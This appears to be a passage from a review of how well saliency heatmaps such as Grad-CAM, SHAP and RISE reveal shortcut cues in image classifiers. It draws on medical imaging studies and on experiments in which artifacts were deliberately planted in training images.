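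Two models with the same AUC produced very different maps. One identified a melanoma with a confidence of 0.999. The other misclassified a melanoma as a mole with a confidence of 0.996, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the image.

The finding has some support because two different methods agree, and one of them, Kernel SHAP, hides parts of the image. But the researchers did not brighten or crop the corners to see whether the prediction changed, and they do not report how often dark corners occur with each diagnosis. The finding also rests on a few notable examples. Most of the maps did not clearly show anything clinically meaningful, and in one the heat covered almost the entire lesion.

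The researchers suggest using the maps only as a warning when the model makes a prediction, since heat on a clearly irrelevant region could be a reason to ignore that prediction.

*CAMEO* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM++ also consistently highlights a ruler in the upper right corner of some HAM10000 images, and attributes this to the ruler's sharp edges. If so, the heat may be little evidence of whether the network uses the ruler for its diagnosis. Erasing the ruler from the images would test this directly. CAMEO instead sets the heat in that corner to zero, which keeps the ruler out of the lesion masks it builds from the maps but doesn't show whether the network relies on it. Earlier work by Bissoto and colleagues, which CAMEO cites, gives some reason for suspicion, since it found that classifiers trained on similar collections stayed accurate even without the lesion in the picture.

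### Fat and artifacts around the heart

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, studied why programs that outline the heart in MRI scans perform differently across racial groups. They trained ResNet-18 networks to predict from a single image whether a person was Black or White, using scans of 218 people from each group in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The networks were right 95.9% of the time.

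Lee and colleagues then inspected Grad-CAM maps for all the test images. The hottest area was in the heart in only 6% of them, elsewhere in the body (for example, in the fat under the skin) in 42%, and on imaging artifacts in 50%. The remaining 2% had no clear peak. Grad-CAM's averaging flaw does not explain this result, because that flaw does not arise in a standard ResNet-18.

To test what the maps suggested, they retrained the networks on altered images. When they cropped the images to a box around the heart, accuracy fell to 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they blurred only the heart, accuracy was still 91.3%. Retraining shows where useful information is available, but it doesn't show what the original networks used. Still, the two results are consistent with each other and with the maps, which makes this the best-confirmed of the medical cases.

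The heart itself contains some information about race. A network given only the experts' outlines of the heart chambers was right 74.2% of the time. The result for the cropped images may therefore understate how much information the heart contains, or the outlines may have helped by showing the heart's position in the full image, which cropping removes.

Fat is a credible cue, because the Black participants had a higher average body mass index (28.6 against 26.9). When Lee and colleagues matched the groups for age and body mass index, accuracy again fell to 55.4%. The role of the artifacts is less clear. Some are echoes of the skin and fat layers, so heat on them may partly reflect fat. By chance, the White participants' scans also came from earlier years on average, and small changes in the scanning procedure could have left traces in the images. Matching the groups by year did not change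 the bias in the outlining programs, but Lee and colleagues do not report how it affected the prediction of race.

The finding was of some practical use, since training the outlining programs on cropped images narrowed the performance gap between the groups but did not close it.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, had people judge a network's features instead of its individual predictions, so that they could cover a dataset as large as ImageNet. Each feature was the average of one of the 2,048 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. They chose a network trained to withstand small image changes designed to fool it, because the features of such networks more often correspond to things people can name.

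For each of 232 classes, they kept the five features that contributed most to the class score on average, for a total of 1,160. Online workers saw the five images in which a feature was strongest, a heatmap of that feature alone, and copies of the images altered to amplify it. Five workers per feature decided whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background.

By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, meaning they did not belong to the main object. They were spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

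Even with a separate heatmap for each feature, it was sometimes unclear what the feature responded to. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the amplified images showed that the wires mattered.

Singla and Feizi then tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on the same regions. For each feature, they took 65 images and added noise to the highlighted region, keeping the noise weak enough that the content stayed recognisable. For the class "drake" (a male duck), the network classified 95.4% of the clean images correctly. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one feature of the object.

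Some other spurious features hardly mattered. Noise on one for "bullet train" lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Another feature was spurious for both "hippopotamus" and "red-breasted merganser", a kind of duck, but noise on it lowered accuracy by 27.7 points for the hippopotamus and 3.1 for the merganser. The workers' labels therefore identify candidates, and the noise test is needed to show which ones affect a given network's accuracy. The test is also limited, because noise may disturb smooth water more than patterned feathers. Singla and Feizi obtained similar results when they equalised the average amount of noise between regions, but that does not rule out this problem.

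### Checks before deployment

Researchers still recommend heatmaps for catching artifacts. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, discuss networks that use photographs of the face or neck to predict whether inserting a breathing tube will be difficult. They argue that AUC would never reveal a network's reliance on background texture or compression artifacts, but that Grad-CAM does, before the model is used on patients. They also warn that a plausible map may not be faithful. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs* uses Grad-CAM to look for obviously irrelevant regions, but acknowledges that this cannot fully exclude shortcuts.

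In *Dual-Branch Fusion Transformer Networks for Remote Parkinson’s Disease Screening via Hand-Drawn Graphics*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer-based network to recognise Parkinson's disease from drawings by 66 people. For healthy people's drawings on smooth paper, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the blank paper rather than the pen strokes. On rough paper, this highlighting disappeared, and the network misclassified every healthy person's drawing as a sign of Parkinson's. The errors are consistent with the network having learned to associate smooth paper with health. But the researchers did not report how many drawings were on rough paper, or test the same drawings with the paper's texture changed.

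The most complete example of a map leading to a repaired model comes from outside the CAM family. *Seeing Why* (2026) computed evidence maps for image classifiers designed for quantum and optical computing. For pictures of leopards, a median of 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel-wide border covering 23% of the image. The leopard pictures had a dark top row. Blanking the border reduced one model's accuracy on leopards to 10%. After the researchers trimmed the images and retrained the model, the border's share of the evidence fell to 17%, and the rest moved to the body and legs.

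Follow-up tests don't always confirm a shortcut that heatmaps suggest. In *Does predictive accuracy reflect anatomical attention in CVM staging?*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that judge a patient's stage of growth from the neck bones in X-rays. They used Grad-CAM for a ResNet-50 and a different method for a transformer. The heatmaps often highlighted rulers and bands of light at the edges of the images. Yet when they trained the ResNet-50 on images cropped to the neck bones, its accuracy on images from the same machines stayed at 53%. On images from another manufacturer's machine, it fell from 43% to 37%, although removing a harmful shortcut should have helped there. The original network may still have used the rulers, because the retrained one could have found other cues that worked equally well. Cropping also removed the teeth and skull, which may contain information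 about growth.

### What the successes have in common

In most of these cases, the cue was visible, away from the object, and easy to recognise as irrelevant. A metal token in the corner of an X-ray, for example, is several heatmap cells away from the lungs, so even a coarse map can separate the two. Someone without radiology training can also tell that the token is not a sign of pneumonia.

Shortcuts are also easier to notice across a set of maps when they appear in roughly the same place in many images, as the tokens, dark corners, rulers and leopard borders do. A fixed position is not essential, though. The water around a duck varies from picture to picture, but the workers could identify such features because they saw several images side by side.

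Cues confined to one part of an image are also easier to test, since researchers can crop, blur or cover them. An imaging property that affects the whole picture is harder to isolate. Zech and colleagues found such a property at Mount Sinai, where a network correctly identified whether each test image came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted brightness and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

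These cases show that heatmaps can expose real shortcuts, but not how often they do. When a shortcut produces an ordinary-looking map, researchers have little reason to investigate, so the shortcut is less likely to appear in a published study.

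## In which documented cases did heatmaps fail to reveal what the network used?

To document a failure, researchers need independent evidence of what information the network could use, which they then compare with the heatmap. The clearest cases come from medical imaging. Some heatmaps had no consistent pattern. Others highlighted a sensible region, although the network's prediction had little to do with disease there. In a few cases the heatmap probably did show the cue, but viewers overlooked it or took it for noise.

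### Maps that gave no usable answer

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained ResNet-18 networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Their dataset had more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites. They took the labels from patients' reports of their diet, as Witherspoon (2025) explains in *Beer, beans, and medicine*. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

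Knee X-rays contain information about the patient and the clinic. According to the news site ZME Science, networks could predict a patient's sex from them with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. The networks could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray. Possible signs of the site include the position of labels and the blacked-out areas that hide patients' details.

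Any of these can be a proxy for diet. Suppose 60% of patients avoid beer at one clinic and 30% at another of the same size. If we pair each beer avoider with each beer drinker, a network that recognises only the clinic ranks the avoider higher in 42% of pairs and ties in another 45%, for an AUC of 0.65. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, found that patients and their outcomes did vary significantly between the centres in this dataset.

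The experiment makes it very likely that the diet predictions relied on stand-ins, but it does not show how much each one contributed. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that when the team removed differences such as the clinical site or the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, the networks picked up other patterns. The article also quotes the study's caution that a network's ability to learn a cue does not mean it uses that cue when it learns another task.

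The team also made heatmaps. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* illustrates the study with one for the beans network, and Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, describes the maps as "spurious". Neither account identifies the method used to make them, so we cannot tell from these accounts whether the maps were faithful. If the network inferred diet partly from sex, and sex from the shape of the bones, then a map highlighting the bones may have been correct, but it would not show that the bones mattered because they revealed the patient's sex.

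The bean label makes a misleading heatmap easier to spot, because no part of a knee could plausibly contain evidence about beans. With a label such as "will need a knee replacement", viewers could easily mistake heat on the joint for a medical discovery, even if the network had used only features that identified the clinic. In *Dartmouth study shows AI could be 'double-edged sword' in medical research* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024), Hill said that people presume such associations must come from the patient's physiology.

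In a larger study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested much more thoroughly where the signal was. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the test images came from a different collection than the training images. Radiologists generally believe they cannot see race in an X-ray.

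Race was the label in this study, so using it was not a shortcut, but it would be one if a network used race to diagnose disease. In an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the researchers took a network trained to detect diseases, froze its convolutional layers, and trained only a new output layer to predict race. Its AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. The disease network's features therefore contained a good deal of information about race, although this doesn't show that its diagnoses depended on that information.

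Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the source of the signal. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. When they clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. Disease may play some part, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. But among patients with no recorded finding, the AUC was at least 0.91 for every group.

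They also argue that the networks were not relying on an artifact of image acquisition. The networks could predict race in images from other hospitals, and networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could predict it too. In two of the three collections, staff had X-rayed all patients in the same locations by the same process. The earlier version concludes more cautiously that acquisition factors alone are not enough to explain the performance.

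The team ran the standard Keras implementation of Grad-CAM on randomly chosen test images, including some that the network had misclassified. Five radiologists examined the heatmaps and found no region that consistently informed the prediction. Grad-CAM's averaging flaw probably does not explain this result, because it does not arise in the standard versions of the networks used for the chest X-rays.

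The researchers then blanked out the smallest rectangle containing every heatmap pixel above a threshold and ran the original network on the altered image. If all the evidence had been inside the rectangle, the AUC should have dropped to about 0.5, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher. The earlier version gave an AUC above 0.86 for this test.

A drop to 0.67 would still be large for networks that started above 0.9, so the highlighted regions probably had some relevance. But the rectangle itself may have caused some of the drop, because the networks had not been trained on X-rays with a block missing. Either way, the map was incomplete, because the rest of the image still held enough information to predict race better than chance.

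Another experiment divided each X-ray into a grid of three by three squares. Removing any one square and training a new network on the rest gave an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91. Training on one square alone gave the following values, arranged here by the square's position in the image:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & 0.88 & 0.87 \\ 0.81 & 0.82 & 0.81 \\ 0.75 & 0.60 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

These figures come from the earlier version and measure how well the network separated White patients from all others. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that in most cases one ninth of the image was enough for almost identical performance. That is accurate for the top row, but it overstates the results for the middle row and is wrong for the bottom row. The values do show that the information was highly redundant, because the network didn't need any single square and several squares were nearly enough on their own.

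It is hard to learn much from a heatmap when many regions of an image carry the same information. The network can learn to use any mixture of those regions, and the mixture may vary from patient to patient. A faithful map of one image would show the mixture for that image, but if a researcher covered the hottest region, the network could still make the prediction from the others.

The signal was also present at more than one level of detail. Networks still predicted race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, and did better than chance on images of only 4 × 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues describe the saliency maps as "non-contributory", which seems right, because the signal had no single location for the maps to highlight.

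Results for the same label can differ between types of scan. In Lee and colleagues' heart MRI study, Grad-CAM pointed away from the heart, and race prediction fell almost to chance when the images were cropped to the heart. Researchers cannot know in advance whether a heatmap will locate the features a network uses, so a diffuse or inconsistent map is a reason for further tests, not evidence that the network has learned nothing.

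### Maps that looked right for the wrong reason

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from, three from the United States (NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR) and one from Spain (PadChest). The task is a useful test of heatmaps because the correct answer is the image's origin, not a diagnosis. The collections may differ somewhat in how common each disease is, but those differences could not identify the source of nearly every image.

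They took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each collection, converted them all to the same file format, compression and dimensions, and put all of each patient's images in either the training data or the test data. They made four versions of the images and trained a separate ResNet-50 on each. The table gives each network's average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is almost equal to accuracy here. Guessing would give about 25%.

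| What the image contained | F1 score | Where Grad-CAM showed heat |
|---|---|---|
| A crop around the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99.3% | Mainly the lungs and heart |
| Lung and heart tissue only | 99.0% | Mainly the lungs and heart |
| Organs and bones as flat shapes | 86.6% | Scattered |
| Outlines of organs and bones only | 88.6% | Scattered |

Blacking out the corners removed the area where labels and markers usually appear, and one version of the images kept only lung and heart tissue. The networks could therefore identify the source from something in the tissue itself or in the way the hospital had recorded it, without a metal token like the one Zech and colleagues found.

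Shuffling the images gave a better idea of what the network used. When Dack and Dai cut the cropped images into patches and shuffled them, the score fell only to 97.8%, so the overall arrangement of the chest was hardly needed. Shuffling individual pixels, which destroys shape and texture but keeps the mix of grey levels, lowered the score to 62.5%. That is still far above chance, so grey levels alone reveal a lot about an image's origin. The gap between the two scores suggests that small-scale patterns matter too.

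Dack and Dai conclude that pixel intensity and texture are the main causes. The texture can't be only the finest detail, since the network still reached 93.7% on cropped images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Randomly adjusting brightness, contrast, blur and sharpness during training barely helped, as thirteen such transformations lowered the score on cropped images by about one percentage point.

Grad-CAM, computed at the last layer with TorchCam, mainly highlighted the lungs and heart in both the cropped and the tissue-only images. Such maps are faithful for a standard ResNet-50, but a radiologist who saw them with the label "pneumonia" would have found them reassuring. As with the invented sharpness network, the maps highlighted a medically relevant area even though the network was using a non-medical property.

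The choice of images also made heat on the lungs likely. Lungs fill most of an image cropped around them, so any map with its heat in the middle will overlap them. In the tissue-only images, everything outside the lungs is black. Heat on the lungs is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on them more than on other regions, and no evidence that it uses signs of disease.

Dack and Dai took the maps' focus on the lungs as a hint that the network relied on intensity and texture, not as a sign that it was behaving well. But the maps would fit equally well if the network relied on the heart's shape. Their argument depends on the shuffling experiments, which separate the shape of the chest from the local properties of the tissue.

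None of these networks diagnosed disease. Their results show that lung tissue in the images still contains information about the source after careful preprocessing. Whether a diagnostic network trained on several collections would use that information depends on how strongly source and disease are linked in the training data.

Eye photographs provide a more tentative example. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in a collection of 1,345 images. The nerve leaves the eye at the optic disc, which has a hollow called the cup. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the cup with that of the whole disc. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease.

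The networks appeared sound at first, because one trained and tested on images of the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, while one trained and tested on images without the disc had an AUC of only 0.58. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the cut-out around the disc in the images of one class but not the other. At the smallest enlargement they tried, the AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0. This suggests that the network was very sensitive to the size of the cut-out, although the test does not isolate size perfectly, because enlarging the cut-out also adds a ring of surrounding tissue.

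This study made its heatmaps with SHAP, which estimates the contributions of image regions by hiding them. SHAP is outside the CAM family but has the same difficulty here. A high score for the disc would fit both a network that compares the cup with the disc, as a doctor does, and one that responds to the disc's size. Even an eye specialist could not tell which by checking whether the heatmap highlighted the disc.

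Researchers still cite heatmaps as evidence that a network learned relevant features. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-18 for sixteen correctly classified scans, eight with cancer and eight without, chosen because the network was most confident about them. In the cancer cases, the heat was mainly in the central prostate and pelvic region. The paper says this supports the view that the network learned clinically relevant features rather than "spurious correlations with image artifacts or background elements".

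The network may well have done so, and the paper reports no artifact that would suggest otherwise. But Dack and Dai's maps also lay on the anatomy a radiologist would examine, even though their network was identifying the source of the image. The prostate maps cannot rule out that the network used differences in prostate texture caused by scanner settings. Choosing the most confident cases does not help, because a strong shortcut would also make the network confident.

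In the normal cases, the prostate maps showed little heat, which the paper describes as consistent with the absence of suspicious findings. Grad-CAM's ReLU could also explain this. It sets cells that count against cancer to zero, so if every cell does, the map is blank whether the network responded to healthy tissue or to an artifact common in normal scans.

### Reassuring maps of COVID-19 networks

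Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays and published heatmaps for them. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics* (2021) describes Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ as the most popular ways to interpret these networks. Researchers presented the heatmaps as a check on the model but differed in how much they concluded from them.

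*CXR-Net* (2021) used Grad-CAM so that radiologists could critically evaluate the network's decisions, but it warned that a radiologist and a network might consider a region important for different reasons. For example, the absence of damage in part of the lung might help to distinguish COVID-19 from another type of pneumonia, so heat on healthy-looking lung could be legitimate. That point is reasonable, but it weakens the check. If heat on both diseased and healthy lung can be legitimate, very few maps with heat inside the chest would count as a warning.

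*CovidAID* (2020) used RISE, which is not a CAM method. RISE covers random parts of an X-ray, here in 1,000 different ways, and records the class score each time. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those with higher scores, so regions that support the class when visible appear hot. The stated purpose was to help rule out over-fitting and confirm that the network focused on features a radiologist would consider right.

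Heatmaps are poorly suited to ruling out over-fitting. Dack and Dai note that COVID-19 networks often had reported accuracies above 99% but mostly proved unusable in clinical practice. They suggest that researchers may have put images of the same patient in both the training and validation sets, which would reward a network for memorising individuals. The network could memorise the shape of someone's ribs or heart, and a heatmap that highlighted those features would look plausible.

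*Deep-COVID* (2020) covered one square of the image at a time and marked the square if this changed the prediction from COVID-19 to non-COVID-19. Its maps for six example images agreed well with the regions a radiologist had marked. Covering squares gives more direct evidence than a gradient does, because the researchers altered the image and observed the result. But the maps show only squares that change the prediction when covered alone.

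Suppose a network predicts COVID-19 when its score is above 3, a text marker adds 2 to the score, and diseased lung adds 4. Covering the lung lowers the score from 6 to 2 and changes the prediction, so the lung appears on the map. Covering the marker lowers the score only to 4, so the marker does not appear, although it supplied a third of the score. In a patient with milder disease, the lung might add only 1.5, for a total of 3.5. Covering either the lung or the marker would then change the prediction, so the marker would appear on this patient's map, but a researcher who looked only at severe cases would not see it.

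In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington examined several recently published networks of this kind. They found that the networks relied on medically irrelevant features that happened to be associated with the disease in the data, according to the university's Allen School (2021). CLP Magazine gives text markers and patient positioning as examples. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, a later paper on training networks with class activation maps, also lists artifacts at the image border in its summary of the study.

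A heatmap could expose some of these cues more easily than others. A text marker occupies its own corner of the image, so heat there would be suspicious. The patient's positioning changes the angle and apparent size of the ribs, heart and lungs, so a network that relied on it could produce heat on the chest, where a radiologist would expect to find signs of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues' findings make shortcuts a serious possibility for *CXR-Net*, *CovidAID* and *Deep-COVID*, but do not establish that these networks used any. The three papers are included here because their heatmaps could have looked much the same if part of the score had come from a marker or the patient's position.

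### Maps that showed the cue but were misread

People can also miss a shortcut that a heatmap does show. DeGrave and colleagues used explanation techniques in their audit and did find the problem. In the Allen School account, Janizek explains that a network may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many images. By his account, the difficulty came partly from looking at too few images, and not only from the heatmap method.

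The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If a text marker stands out on one map in ten, a researcher who looks at six randomly chosen maps has a 53% chance of seeing no such map:

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

If one map in ten shows the marker, the chance that none of sixteen randomly chosen maps will show it is 19%, and with a hundred maps it is less than 0.01%. Published examples are often the clearest or most confident cases, however, and if the marker changes the prediction mainly in doubtful cases, fewer than one in ten of those examples will show it.

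Seeing heat on the marker in one map may not be enough to reveal the shortcut either. Heat in the corner of a single map looks like noise, particularly when the other five maps have heat on the lungs. Only a large, systematic sample can show that the heat repeatedly appears on the same text.

A cue may also have looked like noise in Dack and Dai's networks for flat shapes and outlines. These images contained no tissue, only the sizes, shapes and positions of organs and bones. The Grad-CAM maps seemed random to Dack and Dai, yet a ResNet-50 identified the source of 87% to 89% of the images.

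The network may have used differences in the sizes of the shapes. On average, the left lung filled 16.8% of the image in PadChest but only 12.2% in CheXpert, while the background filled 30.0% in PadChest and 39.9% in CheXpert. Patients varied too much for any single measurement to identify the source reliably, but a network can combine many. The maps that seemed random may therefore have been accurate, because a network that combined measurements would use evidence from several parts of the chest at once, and an accurate map of it would be scattered.

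The supplement to *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* partly supports this reading. It averages Grad-CAM maps from all the network's layers, which makes the heat for shapes and outlines cover a broader range of anatomical structures and look less random. The maps for cropped and tissue-only images change little. Dack and Dai suggest that the network compares the organs' approximate structure with what is typical of each collection.

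This second set of maps is easier to interpret, but that is not evidence that it is more faithful. Grad-CAM is exact for a standard ResNet-50 only at the last layer. Earlier layers respond more to edges, so their maps tend to follow organ outlines whatever the network uses to make its prediction. Dack and Dai's measurements of organ size, which they obtained without heatmaps, are better evidence.

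## How well do heatmaps reveal shortcuts planted by experimenters?

Grad-CAM almost always highlights a conspicuous marker that the network relies on, provided the marker is in the image. It does worse when the marker is absent or when the cue is small or diffuse. Several other heatmap methods also highlight markers that a network hardly uses, and people who see such maps rarely reject a faulty network.

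### Why plant a shortcut?

In a real dataset, nobody knows for certain what the network uses. If a map shows no heat on a hospital tag, the network may be ignoring the tag, or it may be using the tag without the map showing it. Experimenters remove this ambiguity by adding an artifact to one class of training images. They can then add the artifact to new images or remove it, measure how the predictions change, and compare the heatmap with the result. This check also doesn't depend on viewers' expectations, which can lead a user to reject a correct map, as Domeniconi and colleagues point out.

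Planting an artifact does not guarantee that the network will use it. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built an early set of images and networks for which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Yilun Zhou (not the Zhou who introduced CAM), Booth and colleagues (2021) objected that Yang expected heat on an object that went with a certain type of scene, although a network could have recognised the scene from the background alone.

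They raised a similar objection to a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds, in which each animal had its own type of background and a correct heatmap was supposed to highlight only the background. A network they trained on these images could classify them from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so heat on the animal was not necessarily a mistake. Experimenters who plant a shortcut know what a correct heatmap should highlight only if they also show that the network depends on that shortcut.

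### A white square on pictures of cars

*Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook that Stan Birchfield produced largely with an AI model, contains a small experiment with a planted shortcut. Two networks learned to tell cats from cars in 32 × 32 pixel photographs, with 300 training images per class. One trained on the original images, and the other on a version in which a white 5 × 5 pixel square covered the top left corner of every car picture.

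The textbook then compares Grad-CAM with a plain saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the class score. The last two columns give the share of images in which the hottest point fell inside the square's 25 pixels.

| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Saliency peak in corner | Grad-CAM peak in corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
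| Trained with squares | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with squares | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The second network relied on the square, since it was far less accurate without it. The first network reached 86.5% on clean images, so the square made little difference to it. On marked images, Grad-CAM separated the two networks perfectly. This was an easy test, though, with one network of each kind and a bright square that was always in the same place, usually well away from the object.

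The 92% on clean images is harder to interpret. The corner covers only 2.4% of the image, so chance cannot explain the result. But a filter that detects white squares should be inactive in an empty corner, so the heat must come from something else.

The corner of a clean image may be hot on the map for "cat" because a filter responds to an ordinary corner with no square in it. For this network, an empty corner is real evidence for "cat", so that heat would be faithful. Zhou and colleagues note more generally that if a network can use an artifact's absence, heat is correct where the artifact would have been. Another possibility is that some filters respond to the corner whatever it contains, for example because convolutional layers usually surround the image with a border of zeros. The corner could then be hot without helping the network choose between the classes. Changing the corner of clean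 images and measuring the effect on the score would help separate these explanations.

The textbook takes the result as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more than plain saliency when the marker is absent. That may be right for this network. A viewer who didn't know about the square might well dismiss heat on an empty patch of background as noise, although heat on the same patch in nine maps out of ten would be hard to ignore.

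### Green squares, yellow eyes and traffic lights

Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues compared 13 methods in a similar test in *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* (2023). They put a green square in the bottom right corner of half the pictures in a German traffic sign dataset and trained networks to tell the marked pictures from the unmarked ones. Only the square distinguished the classes, and all the networks were more than 99% accurate.

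Their score for a heatmap adjusts to the size of the cue. If the square covers 400 pixels, they take the 400 hottest pixels of the map and count the share that fall inside the square. They used the same score in two tasks with natural cues. In one, cartoon villains had yellow eyes and heroes had white eyes. In the other, the network had to tell red traffic lights from green ones. The results for ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM is the same as CAM apart from negative values, include the following:

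| Method | Green square | Eye colour | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Plain gradients | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fast-CAM | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Grad-CAM was about as good as the other methods on the square, but clearly worse than plain gradients on the other two cues. Its coarse grid is probably part of the reason. An eye may be much smaller than a grid cell, so the hottest pixels form a blob that covers the eye and much of the face. Such a map could still show a viewer roughly where to look, but it would not single out the eyes. The traffic light images were cropped to the signal, so the coarse grid seems to explain less of the difference there.

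The published green-square results for Eigen-CAM, Eigen Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Poly-CAM match those of four other methods to four decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the green-square results for the four named methods are best ignored.

Szczepankiewicz and colleagues also moved and enlarged the square, and inspected the maps from their smallest network by eye. When the square grew, plain gradients and five other methods still highlighted its original area, while the area highlighted by Grad-CAM grew towards the size of the new square. They conclude that the group that includes Grad-CAM is biased by the content of the image. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a convolutional filter can respond to green anywhere. If the added green also raised the score, the maps with the larger highlighted area were more faithful. Measuring the score with parts of the enlarged square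 covered would have shown which group was right.

### Looking for a marker that is not there

On traffic signs without the square, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues found that plain gradients marked the bottom right corner, while Grad-CAM highlighted seemingly random structures instead. This is the opposite of the textbook's result, in which Grad-CAM did better than plain saliency on unmarked images.

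Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give another example in which Grad-CAM failed to reveal the effect of an absent marker. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of every training image of a sheep, left the cow images unchanged, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. On one such image, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. A viewer would probably attribute the error to the sheep's appearance, although the likely cause was the missing square.

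Bacha and George expect this because the square is not in the image. When the marker is absent, the filter that detects it adds nothing to the map, as with the missing metal tag in the hospital example. The map can highlight the corner only if other filters respond there, as they apparently did in the textbook's network. One example image is not enough to determine how often either case occurs.

Gradient maps can also fail to reveal a planted shortcut when it is absent from the image. In 2022, Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* examined networks that had learned to recognise cats by a watermark. When all the cats in the training data had the watermark, most of the strongest gradients on marked images lay in the watermark's area, and maps of unmarked images usually still highlighted that area, though less clearly. When only half the training cats had it, the network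 still misclassified many unmarked cats as dogs, but very few of their maps highlighted the area. The article acknowledges that the network may have misclassified some of these cats for other reasons, since it had also learned features of the animals.

That weaker link is probably closer to real datasets, where artifacts seldom appear in every image of a class. With such a link, a researcher who inspects only unmarked images, or only the network's mistakes on them, can miss a shortcut that would be obvious in a marked image.

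### Making the artifact the only clue

Zhou and colleagues tested five methods, including Grad-CAM, in the experiment that best guarantees the network uses the artifact. They randomly labeled photographs of two similar bird species, so nothing in the original images could predict the labels, and then added an artifact to every image with the positive label. A network that ignores the artifact has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its probability of reaching 95% by chance on 200 test images is below $10^{-43}$.

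The experimenters trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each with one of five artifacts: a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, random noise or a watermark. Each artifact affected only part of the image. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these the correct heatmap should have almost all its heat in the affected area. In images without the artifact, that area is where the artifact would have been.

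None of the five methods consistently came close to this. SHAP, which hides parts of the image to estimate their contributions, did best. On average, it put 69% of the heat in areas that covered 40% of the image. Watermarks were easier to detect when present than when absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks defaulted to the negative class unless they detected the watermark.

This measure is somewhat unfair to Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid spreads heat beyond the edges of a narrow watermark even if every cell's value is correct. Another test is less affected by this problem. A network must depend more on the artifact as its accuracy rises during training, so the share of heat in the affected area should also rise, at any resolution. The share rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was slight or noisy for the other combinations.

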